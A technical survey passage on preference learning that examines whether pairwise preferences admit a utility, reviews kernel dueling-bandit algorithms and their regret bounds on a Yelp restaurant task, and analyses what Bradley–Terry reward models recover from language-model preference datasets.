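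In the citation data, publication date is a utility that predicts the direction of nearly every citation, because papers normally cite earlier papers. Cycles must therefore be rare, yet the product kernel still wins by 8 points. The models' only inputs were word embeddings of titles and abstracts, which don't give the date. When the features leave out part of the utility, the win probability given those features need not be a utility difference, even if the items themselves have a perfect ranking. A better score for the product kernel may therefore reflect missing features more than cycles.

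Chau and colleagues also report a clustering coefficient for each dataset as a proxy for how hard it is to rank. The coefficient measures how often two opponents of the same item have also met each other. A round robin with no upsets would score as high as one with many cycles, so the high value for football (0.54) is not evidence of inconsistency.

None of the four datasets records what a person prefers. The closest case is in the appendix of Hu and colleagues' paper, where they used browsing sessions on a fashion website and counted a clicked garment as beating those the visitor only viewed. On 85,144 such comparisons, the product kernel had an AUC of 0.66 and the utility model 0.65. The product-kernel model also used information about the visitor, such as year of birth, which may account for the difference.

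The product kernel has a clearer advantage in Pokémon battles, where the rules favour some types against others. Fire Pokémon, for example, take double damage from water attacks. Hu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for the product kernel and 0.82 for the utility model. But the difference kernel predicted better when Chau and colleagues simulated data from a single utility and kept only a few comparisons. Waegeman and colleagues list bacteria, fungi and lizards among the known cases of intransitivity, but concede that relations in most applications are fairly transitive.

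### Splitting a preference into a utility and a remainder

We can ask how far data are from a utility without choosing between the two kernels. Take any antisymmetric function h, and let f(x) be the average of h(x, y) over a chosen distribution of opponents y. Then

h(x, y) = [f(x) − f(y)] + r(x, y),

where the remainder r averages to zero over each item's opponents. Among all utility differences, f(x) − f(y) is the closest to h in average squared error.

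Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. If all three items are equally common opponents, the averages are f(A) = 1, f(B) = 0 and f(C) = −1. The utility differences for these pairs are 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting them from the log-odds leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which is a pure cycle.

In this example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the preferences contain no cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, make the general point that a nonzero cyclic part makes preferences intransitive only if it outweighs the linear part, which is the utility difference. Here, C would start to beat A only if the cyclic part grew from 1 to more than 2. A statistical test that rejects Bradley–Terry therefore does not by itself show that people's preferences are intransitive.

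Koriyama and Liang measure non-additive structure by the largest error that remains after choosing the best sum of a function of x and a function of y. Finding this number exactly can be difficult, but they bound it with the triangle defect Δ, the largest absolute value of h(x, y) + h(y, z) + h(z, x) over any three items. For an antisymmetric h,

Δ/3 ≤ non-additivity ≤ largest remainder ≤ Δ.

In the example, Δ = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the largest remainder is 1, so the non-additivity is exactly 1.

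The size of the remainder depends partly on the assumed link function. If Bradley–Terry holds with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the triangle defect is zero in log-odds but 0.23 + 0.23 − 0.38 = 0.08 in win probabilities minus one half. Data from Thurstone's model would likewise show a little non-additivity in log-odds. However, a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time rules out a utility under every link.

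The split also changes how we should read an experiment by Waegeman and colleagues, who simulated 400 species with ten attributes each, drawn uniformly at random. They set the probability that one species beats another to the share of attributes on which it scores higher. These contests are often intransitive. After training on 1,200 pairs, the product kernel had a mean squared error of 0.0107, compared with 0.0280 for always predicting the average.

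They did not test the difference kernel, but we can calculate how well a utility could do. Averaging over opponents gives each species a utility equal to the mean of its ten attributes. Differences in this utility account for two thirds of the variance in win probability, leaving an error of about 0.009. That is lower than the product kernel's error, even though this world was built to produce cycles. A utility model would still have to learn these values from data, but a linear model has only ten weights to estimate.

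### Cycles in language-model preference data

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* applies the same split to reward models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each response a scalar reward and a vector v. They model the log-odds that one response is preferred to another as the difference in rewards plus vᵀWv′, where the matrix W makes the second term antisymmetric. This is a neural-network version of adding the difference kernel to the product kernel.

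They prefer the sum to the vector term alone because the vector term cannot always represent an option that beats everything in a cycle. In two dimensions, an option beats those whose vectors lie within half a turn of its own on one side. The vectors in a cycle surround the origin, so no half-plane contains them all and no option can beat them all. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the vector term cannot represent a dominant option. With the scalar reward, the model can give that option a higher score.

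On RewardBench 2, a test in which reward models pick the best of several responses, the gains over Bradley–Terry were small. With Gemma-2B, Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%, the best vector-only model 56.4% and the combined model 57.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combined model scored 71.0% and Bradley–Terry 70.1%. Design changes mattered about as much. Removing the limit on vector length from a larger version of the Llama model raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%. Scores also depend on picking correct answers, which a utility can represent. To test cycles directly, Huang and colleagues had to construct them from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses.

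*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models judging long answers to questions violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, and a judge who followed Bradley–Terry exactly, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, would do so in 13%. Rates like those reported are therefore compatible with a utility if the judgments are noisy, and only repeated judgments of the same pairs could show whether the cycles persist.

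The order of the options within each pair can also create cycles. A model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the pairs are presented as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies the order for this reason when measuring the intransitivity of Llama 3 judges.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines the choices of 20 models and finds fewer cycles among the more capable ones. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 on questions from Quora, and −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Some cycles may also come from mixing several consistent orderings, as with the three raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026)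 shows that such a mixture can explain cycles in a model's pooled answers.

These studies concern choices by models, so they are at most indirect evidence about the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models.

### When someone has to choose one option

Even where cycles are real, a utility can still be useful in practice. If the three raters must share one answer, two of them will prefer some other answer whichever one they get. A more accurate model of their preferences would predict this disagreement but would not determine which answer to give. Someone has to add a rule for choosing, and a natural one is to give each option a utility equal to its average score against the others.

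The rule's scores depend on how common each opponent is assumed to be. In the raters' cycle, all three answers score zero if they are equally common opponents. If half of the opponents are B, then A scores 0.17, B scores 0 and C scores −0.17, although nobody's preferences have changed. But when h is an exact utility difference, changing the mix of opponents shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

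Koriyama and Liang show that this average is also a good starting point for methods that keep the full pairwise preferences. They study one method that looks for the equilibrium of a game between language models and another that repeatedly replaces a response with a preferred one. When the non-additivity is small, the first step of each method is nearly the same as RLHF with the average as the reward, and later steps correct for the non-additive part.

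The remainder is more useful when people aren't limited to one answer. Benavoli and colleagues model a shopper who can choose several laptops and keeps each one that no other laptop beats on all of several utilities, such as speed and weight. In the raters' cycle, a person who keeps drawing answers at random needs three draws on average to reach their favourite. If each new answer is the one that most raters prefer to the current one, the average falls to two.

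## Restaurant recommendation: confidence bounds for kernel preference models

Suppose we want to find a person's favourite restaurant by showing them two at a time and asking which they prefer. Pásztor and colleagues built this task from Yelp reviews of 275 Philadelphia restaurants by 20 frequent reviewers, and Kayal and colleagues reused it. There are 37,675 possible pairs, so we need a kernel to use what we learn about some restaurants to predict preferences for others. An OpenAI model converts the text of each restaurant's reviews into 32 numbers, and the kernel compares restaurants using these numbers.

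The experiment simulates all the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, using each user's star ratings as the utilities. The data contain 2,563 reviews for 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, so more than half of the utilities are predicted from the ratings of similar users. Kayal and colleagues rescale the utilities to between −3 and 3.

The algorithm is scored by its cumulative regret, which is the sum of the regret from each comparison. The regret from one comparison is the probability that the user's favourite would beat a restaurant, averaged over the two restaurants shown, minus one half. If the favourite would beat one restaurant 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the regret is 0.15. It is zero only when both restaurants are as good as the favourite, so to keep the total low, an algorithm has to show good restaurants while it is still learning which ones are good.

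### A guarantee for one fixed utility

The confidence bounds here treat the utility f as fixed and unknown, and assume only that its RKHS norm is at most B. The only randomness is in the answers. For every such f, the bound fails with probability at most δ, even if f is untypical of the prior that a posterior interval would average over.

Write z for a pair of restaurants, h(z) for their true utility difference, ĥ(z) for the difference fitted by penalised logistic regression with the difference kernel k_D, and F for the logistic function. The bound has the form

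|F(ĥ(z)) − F(h(z))| ≤ β σ(z),

where

σ²(z) = k_D(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λκI)⁻¹ k(z).

This is the earlier Gaussian-process variance formula, with K and k(z) now containing values of k_D. It treats each comparison as a numerical measurement of the utility difference with noise variance λκ, where λ is the penalty strength. The formula still doesn't depend on the answers.

The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs, where p is the probability that the first option wins. In the four-item example, n comparisons of a pair gave a variance of 1/(n·p(1 − p)), so κ is the variance from a single comparison of the most lopsided pair. It would be 4 if every pair were tied, but it is 405 for utilities between −3 and 3 and exceeds 22,000 for utilities between −5 and 5. The formula for σ treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as one of the most lopsided pair.

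The multiplier β depends on how we choose the pairs. If we choose them without looking at the answers, Kayal and colleagues give, for any one pair,

β = ¼ (B + ½ √(2κ ln(2/δ)/λ)).

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function and converts an error in utility into an error in probability. The first term covers the bias from shrinking the fit towards zero, which grows with the norm of the utility. The second covers the noise in the answers.

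These bounds are very wide. For two restaurants that the kernel treats as unrelated, with B = 3, κ = 405, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is 7.6, and we would have to compare them about 93,000 times before the bound on their win probability was narrower than ±0.5. An ordinary 95% interval for a win rate is about ±0.1 after 100 comparisons. Most of the difference comes from κ. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a tighter bound for a related problem by weighting each observation according to its noise level.

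### Choosing pairs with and without the answers

When earlier answers influence later questions, the errors no longer average out in the usual way. Suppose a restaurant has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. We ask about it once, and ask again only if it loses. Its observed win rate is 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%.

MaxMinLCB, the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues, uses the answers so far to choose each question. It first drops every restaurant that another probably beats. It then pairs each remaining restaurant with the opponent that gives it the smallest lower confidence bound on its probability of winning. The algorithm shows the pair for which this bound is highest. If the utility were known exactly, both restaurants in the pair would be the favourite.

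Its confidence bound has to hold for all pairs and at all times, whatever rule selected the questions. Pásztor and colleagues prove this for

β = ¼ (4B + 2 √(2κ(Γ + ln(1/δ))/λ)).

The new quantity Γ is the maximum information gain,

Γ(T) = max ½ ln det(I + K/(λκ)),

where the maximum is over all choices of T pairs. It is the most that T comparisons could reveal about h if they were numerical measurements with noise variance λκ. With 275 restaurants, κ = 405 and λ = 1, it is at most 4.8 after 2,000 comparisons. With a continuous range of options it keeps growing, because there is always finer detail to learn. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν on d-dimensional options, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)).

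Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, showed that for numerical scores, the extra Γ is necessary in any bound that holds for all kernels. They constructed a kernel and a way of choosing questions for which the error at a point fixed in advance reaches the wider bound, up to a constant factor, with probability at least 6/11. It is still unknown whether the extra Γ is necessary for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, which are the ones people use in practice.

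### Asking in rounds

Kayal and colleagues avoid the wider bound by dividing the questions into rounds. Their algorithm, MR-LPF, starts with all the restaurants as candidates and repeats the following steps.

1. Compare the pair of candidates with the largest σ, update σ, and continue until the round ends.
2. Fit the utility differences to the answers from this round only.
3. Discard every candidate for which the upper confidence bound on its probability of beating some other candidate is below one half.

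Since σ doesn't depend on the answers, we could choose all the questions for a round before asking any of them. But the candidates depend on answers from earlier rounds, so each fit starts afresh. With 2,000 comparisons, the rounds have 45, 300, 775 and 880 questions.

The rounds also reduce the effect of κ. If the first round is long enough, the survivors have similar utilities, and each beats any other between 25% and 75% of the time. Within this group 1/(p(1 − p)) is at most 5.3, so later rounds can use 6 in place of κ.

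However, the first round still needs on the order of κ² comparisons, and it contains only about √T. The guarantee therefore applies only when T exceeds a threshold T₀ that grows roughly as the fourth power of κ. Kayal and colleagues call T₀ a constant because it doesn't depend on T, but with the Yelp utilities, λ = 0.05 as in the experiments, and δ = 0.1, it is more than 10¹⁶.

The proof of the narrower bound also has a gap. In kernel ridge regression, the prediction error is a weighted sum of the errors in the answers, and the weights depend only on the questions. In logistic regression, the weights also depend on the fitted utility and therefore on the answers, but the proof uses an inequality for fixed weights. The weights vary little once the fit is close to the truth, so the argument may be repairable, but the published version doesn't repair it.

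### Three regret rates

POP-BO (Xu et al., 2024) keeps one option from the previous comparison and pairs it with the option that has the highest upper confidence bound against it. The table compares the three algorithms' published guarantees, omitting logarithmic factors. The last three columns give the growth with T for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | 1 dimension | 5 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
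|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (ΓT)^(3/4) | T^0.88 | T^1.13 | T^1.40 |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²Γ√T | T^0.67 | T | T^1.36 |
| MR-LPF | √(ΓT) | T^0.58 | T^0.75 | T^0.93 |

Regret cannot exceed T/2, so an exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing. Only MR-LPF has a meaningful rate in all three columns, assuming its proof can be repaired.

The Yelp experiments use the squared-exponential kernel, for which Γ grows only as a power of ln T. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, quote the exact order as (ln T)^(d+1)/(ln ln T)^d, which is about 10¹⁹ for d = 32 and T = 2,000. The information gain in the Yelp task is small regardless of this rate for continuous options, because there are only 275 restaurants.

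### Are comparisons as good as scores?

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed. This is surprising because each comparison provides only one bit. Their bound for Matérn kernels shows that about 1/ε^(2+d/ν) comparisons are enough to bring the favourite's probability of beating the chosen option within ε of one half. This matches the known lower bound for scores, up to logarithmic factors.

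To show that comparisons can't do better, Kayal and colleagues note that anyone can turn noisy scores for two options into a comparison by checking which is higher. An algorithm for comparisons therefore also works with scores, using two per comparison. They call this argument informal because Bradley–Terry comparisons correspond to scores with Gumbel noise, while the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes the same kind of reduction rigorous for a linear link function. The reduction is exact with Thurstone's link, because his model is a comparison of two scores with Gaussian noise.

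For Bradley–Terry, we can adapt the proof by Ma and Scarlett, who showed that regret with scores must grow at least as fast as √(TΓ/ln T). They constructed many nearly flat utilities, each with a different best option, and bounded how much the data could distinguish them from a completely flat one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one score of an option with utility f and Gaussian noise of variance 2, it is f²/4. For one Bradley–Terry comparison of options with utilities f and f′, it is

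ln cosh((f − f′)/2) ≤ (f − f′)²/8 ≤ (f² + f′²)/4.

A comparison is therefore no more informative in this sense than two such scores. The main part of the proof then extends to any finite set of options on which the utility can vary in enough different ways.

The lower bound is thus sound, but the upper bound is less well supported because it depends on the unrepaired proof and on T exceeding T₀. The claim is still plausible. If two scores have errors with the same variance as Gumbel errors, subtracting them estimates the utility difference with a variance of 3.3. One comparison gives a variance of 4 when the options are tied, which is nearly as good, but 405 when they are 6 units apart. Comparisons are therefore efficient for choosing among good options but not for measuring how bad the worst ones are.

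### What the experiments show

Pásztor and colleagues tested six rules for choosing pairs, all with the same type of confidence bound. One, MultiSBM, is POP-BO's rule with this type of bound. Another, MaxInP, picks the most uncertain pair of candidates, as MR-LPF does, but updates the candidates after every answer. The table shows mean regret after 2,000 comparisons, with standard errors over 20 runs, on Yelp and two standard test functions.

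| Rule | Yelp | Ackley | Branin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 175 ± 22 | 56 ± 2 | 104 ± 13 |
| MultiSBM | 199 ± 25 | 65 ± 0.5 | 89 ± 13 |
| MaxInP | 409 ± 15 | 120 ± 1 | 340 ± 2 |

On Yelp, MaxMinLCB's regret means the favourite restaurant would beat those shown about 59% of the time on average. Its lead over MultiSBM is smaller than the margin of error. Across Yelp and seven test functions, MaxMinLCB had the lowest mean regret in four of the eight cases. Pásztor and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms the alternatives is too strong, although it was never far behind the best rule.

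In Kayal and colleagues' experiments, MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on Yelp, on the Ackley function and on functions generated from the kernels. Its regret was high in the early rounds and dropped sharply each time the algorithm discarded candidates. It's odd that MR-LPF did so well when MaxInP, which chooses pairs in the same way, did so badly.

The choice of β may explain much of this. On Yelp, Kayal and colleagues tried five values for each algorithm and kept the best, which was 2 for MaxMinLCB and 0.1 for MR-LPF. With λ = 0.05, B = 3 and δ = 0.1, the theorem for MR-LPF requires a β of more than 70 in the first round and about 9 later. With β = 0.1, the margin for uncertainty is at most 14 percentage points, so MR-LPF discards any restaurant with a predicted win probability below 36% against some other candidate. It starts discarding after a first round of 45 comparisons, which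 can involve at most 90 of the 275 restaurants. This value of β works well in the simulation, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. For the synthetic functions, both algorithms used β = 1.

The guarantees also assume that we know the kernel, the norm bound B and the link function. The link is correct in these experiments because the simulated answers come from the Bradley–Terry model. Pásztor and colleagues tuned B, λ, and the kernel's variance and length-scale separately for each rule. Kayal and colleagues fixed the length-scale at 0.1 and λ at 0.05. Tuning by regret requires knowing the user's favourite, which a real recommender is trying to find.

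Any utility on 275 distinct restaurants belongs to the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel, but its norm may be large. With a length-scale of 0.1, two restaurants whose embeddings are 0.5 apart have a similarity of about 4 in a million. If most pairs are at least that far apart, the squared norm is roughly the sum of the 275 squared utilities. For typical utilities of ±1.5, the norm bound B would have to be about 25. With similarities this low, the kernel would also carry almost no information from one restaurant to another.

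### Moving the curvature constant out of the main term

Ben Yahmed and colleagues treat κ differently in their 2026 algorithm, GINOP, which works without rounds. It keeps a set of plausible utilities, namely those that fit the answers nearly as well as the best one. It then shows the pair (x, x′) that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the best-fitting utility and ω is the largest disagreement between plausible utilities about the difference between x and x′. The first two terms favour good options. The third favours informative pairs, and it is zero if x and x′ are the same.

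As learning proceeds, GINOP compares options close to the best, where one comparison has a variance of about 4. Its regret bound therefore has a main term without κ and a second term with κ that doesn't grow with √T. For linear utilities with d features, the bound is of order d√T + κd³. The first term matches the known lower bound, so in this case comparisons are as efficient as scores in the long run. But with ten features and utilities between −5 and 5, the second term is larger until about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

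Ben Yahmed and colleagues make the same efficiency claim for general utilities, but their result for kernels is weaker. The main term of their regret bound is of order Γ√T at best, compared with √(ΓT) for the best score-based methods, and the term with κ grows as Γ³. In their experiment with the Ackley function, GINOP had lower regret than MaxMinLCB and POP-BO, and MR-LPF came close to GINOP. This fits the theory, since GINOP and MR-LPF are the two algorithms designed to limit the effect of κ.

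### Comparing whole sequences of choices

Sometimes people judge a whole sequence of choices, such as an evening out, and can't say how much each step contributed. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study this problem in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. In each episode, the learner follows two plans from the same starting point for H steps each, and chance partly determines what happens after each action. The person then says only which sequence was better. The probability that they choose a given sequence follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the difference in total reward between the two.

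The learner must estimate the reward of each step from comparisons of sequences' total rewards, and learn how actions change the situation. It can't choose the most uncertain pair of sequences because it doesn't know what will happen when it acts. Instead, the algorithm, PROSTO, adds a random function drawn from a Gaussian process to the estimated reward. The function varies most in the directions that earlier comparisons have explored least, so plans based on this sum tend to lead there.

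Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the average regret per episode goes to zero for every Matérn kernel, which nobody had shown before for this kind of feedback. The average falls slowly. With ν = 2.5 and two numbers in total describing the situation and action, the regret over K episodes grows like K^0.80, so halving the average takes about 33 times as many episodes. With five numbers, it grows like K^0.92, and halving the average takes about 4,000 times as many.

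The constant κ multiplies the whole bound and grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-step sequences can differ by 10, and κ again exceeds 22,000. Nobody knows whether a better rate is possible. The best methods for numerical rewards divide the space of situations into small regions and learn about each one separately, which doesn't work when a single answer covers a sequence that passes through many regions.

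## Four language-model preference datasets: what a reward model recovers

A preference dataset for language models is a list of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one the rater preferred. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that such a dataset has little in common with a tournament. At the time of their paper, Arena had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears just once.

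The comparison graph is then a collection of isolated edges, so reward models must rely on features that answers share. Pukdee and colleagues study what such a model recovers when the Bradley–Terry model holds and when it doesn't, and they test part of their theory on four public datasets.

### One free constant for every prompt

Raters almost always compare answers to the same prompt. If a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x fits these comparisons, then r(x, y) + f(x) fits equally well for any function f, because f(x) cancels from every difference. As with the four items, there is one free constant for each connected part of the comparison graph. Without comparisons across prompts, each prompt has at least one connected part of its own, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has at least 10,000 free constants.

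A fitted reward model still gives every answer a score, and the features determine the level of that score. Suppose raters prefer longer answers to the same prompt, and a linear model learns to add 0.5 for every 100 words. Answers to a factual question have about 100 words and get 0.5 for length, while essays have about 800 words and get 4. Raters never compared an essay with a factual answer, so the gap of 3.5 comes from assuming that length is worth the same between prompts as within them.

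Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts would connect the graph and could leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. But raters would have to decide whether a good essay is better than a good factual answer, and their choices might partly reflect which prompt they found more interesting.

### Why the constants do not affect the trained model

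For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of answer y under the language model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the fine-tuned model. The last stage of RLHF maximises the expected reward minus the penalty,

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

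β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the normalised product of the reference probability and exp(r/β).

Adding a constant c to every reward for the prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so π* stays the same. Rescaling the rewards can change π*. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, A's reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. Then π* gives A 65% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves this unchanged, but doubling them raises it to 93%, as halving β would.

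The constants f(x) do not change which policy is best, even if the language model is not flexible enough to reach π* for every prompt. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, so f(x) adds the same amount to every policy's objective.

These constants can still slow training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that a poorly chosen constant can make the gradient estimates very noisy. If two equally likely answers have rewards 1 and 0, and we ignore the penalty, a gradient estimated from one sampled answer has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the mean at 0.25 but raises the standard deviation to 2.75, so the same precision takes 121 times as many samples. Engineers usually subtract a baseline for each prompt to avoid this.

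DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, directly uses the free constant. The term β ln Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the reward difference depends only on the answers' probabilities under π* and π_ref. We can put those probabilities into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This amounts to choosing the constant for which Z = 1. In the example, A's reward becomes 0.59 and B's becomes −0.41, but these values are no more absolute than any other pair with a difference of 1.

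### Where the constants matter

Comparing reward-model scores across prompts is unsafe, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit to comparisons between answers to the same prompt unchanged. This matters when developers generate several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best ones. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes selecting either the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In its example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. If we add 0.7 to all four scores for the fifth prompt, the top five become its four answers and one answer to the third prompt. The best answer to each prompt stays the same.

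A fixed quality threshold has the same problem. With the length-based reward above, a rule that accepts answers scoring at least 2 could pass a poor essay and reject an excellent short answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning. It recommends adding a calibration layer for safety gating, which blocks answers that look unsafe, and for routing, which decides which model should handle a request. But a calibration curve based only on the score can't correct a shift that varies by prompt. The calibration would also have to depend on the prompt, and fitting it would require information beyond comparisons within prompts.

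The constants cancel from the difference between two language models' average scores if both models answer the same prompts, but not if one answers coding questions and the other writes poems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on the trained model, rather than reading its raw score as a utility.

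### When Bradley–Terry fits

Even the differences within a prompt are meaningful only if some reward can reproduce the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. For one prompt, let p₊(y) be the probability that the winning answer in a comparison is y, and p₋(y) the probability that the losing answer is y. Suppose the winner and the loser are independent. A comparison in which A beats B then has probability p₊(A)p₋(B), and one in which B beats A has probability p₊(B)p₋(A). The odds that A beats B are therefore

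[p₊(A)/p₋(A)] / [p₊(B)/p₋(B)],

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward r(y) = ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

Pukdee and colleagues show a weaker converse. If Bradley–Terry holds, *some* dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities, but winners and losers in the actual dataset need not be independent. For example, if raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly and compare each pair of three answers equally often, the winner and loser are dependent, because an answer is never compared with itself and so knowing the winner rules out that answer as the loser.

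Pukdee and colleagues suggest using the condition as a diagnostic. For example, if someone creates each winner by editing the loser, the two answers are strongly dependent, and the researchers take this as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be wrong. This is weak evidence, because if every bad answer has its own edited version, the comparison graph has no loops, and some reward fits whatever the win rates are. The same is true of any dataset in which each answer appears only once. Such data can show that no reward based on a particular set of features fits, but not that no reward fits at all.

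Developers can also make the condition hold by drawing winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, but the reward may not be the one they wanted. If the strong model writes long answers 80% of the time and the weak model 50% of the time, the odds that a long answer beats a short one are 4 to 1. The reward for length is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, although no person has expressed a preference for long answers.

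### What training returns when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues show that, for any dataset, the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. The average is over the pairs that raters compared, weighted by how often they compared each pair. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities on those pairs, and matches them exactly if a perfect fit exists.

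When no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the closest one depends on how often raters compared each pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where A is the best and C the worst. Raters notice some differences more easily than others, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if raters compare the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B wins more comparisons in total, and predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time. If raters compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the model would rank A first.

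More data of the same kind would not correct the ranking. Xing also finds that human votes from Arena have a cyclic part too large to be sampling noise, though those votes pool many prompts and voters.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result in a small simulation with 16 items, each described by 128 random numbers. The items serve as both prompts and answers. A two-layer neural network generates the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1, and the reward model has the same design. In one version the simulated choices follow Bradley–Terry, and in the other the researchers added preference cycles. The table shows averages over five runs.

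| Comparisons | Reward error, model right | Reward error, model wrong | Probability error, model right | Probability error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The fitted rewards approach the same target in both versions, and the difference between 0.10 and 0.07 is within the margin of error. The predicted probabilities remain much worse when the model is wrong, because no reward can reproduce the cycles.

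The common target results from the simulation's design. Pukdee and colleagues balanced the cycles so that each answer gains as many wins as it loses, which leaves the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. Xing's example has no such balance, and its reward is misleading. The simulation therefore confirms the theorem, but it isn't evidence that rewards usually remain reliable when the model is wrong.

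The same data could give an error below 2.8 points. By a rough calculation, fitting a separate utility to each of the 16 answers for each prompt would give an error of about 1.7 points from the same 131,072 comparisons. The difference probably comes from imperfect training of the network.

### Connectivity

A reward model can fit the training comparisons well and still fail on the pairs that matter. Pukdee and colleagues measure this risk with a number they call connectivity. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and calculate

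The ratio is the average squared disagreement about utility differences on the training pairs, divided by the average over prompts of the variance of f − g among test answers to the same prompt.

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is close to zero, two rewards can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs but disagree substantially on the test answers, so we can't determine from the data which is right. The upper bound on the error in utility differences is inversely proportional to the connectivity.

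For m separate items that are equally common in the test, connectivity is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. If the only pairs compared are {A, B} and {C, D}, connectivity is 0. Adding the pair {B, C} and comparing all three pairs equally often raises it to 0.78. Comparing all six pairs equally often raises it to 2.67.

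For a linear reward w·φ(x, y), the calculation uses two matrices. Σ_P is the average of (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))ᵀ over the training pairs, the matrix from the earlier discussion of linear utilities, which Zhu and colleagues used to bound errors in the weights. Σ_Q is the covariance of the features among test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest value of wᵀΣ_P w / wᵀΣ_Q w, which is the smallest eigenvalue of

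Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2).

If we rescale the features so that Σ_Q is the identity matrix, this is just the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_P.

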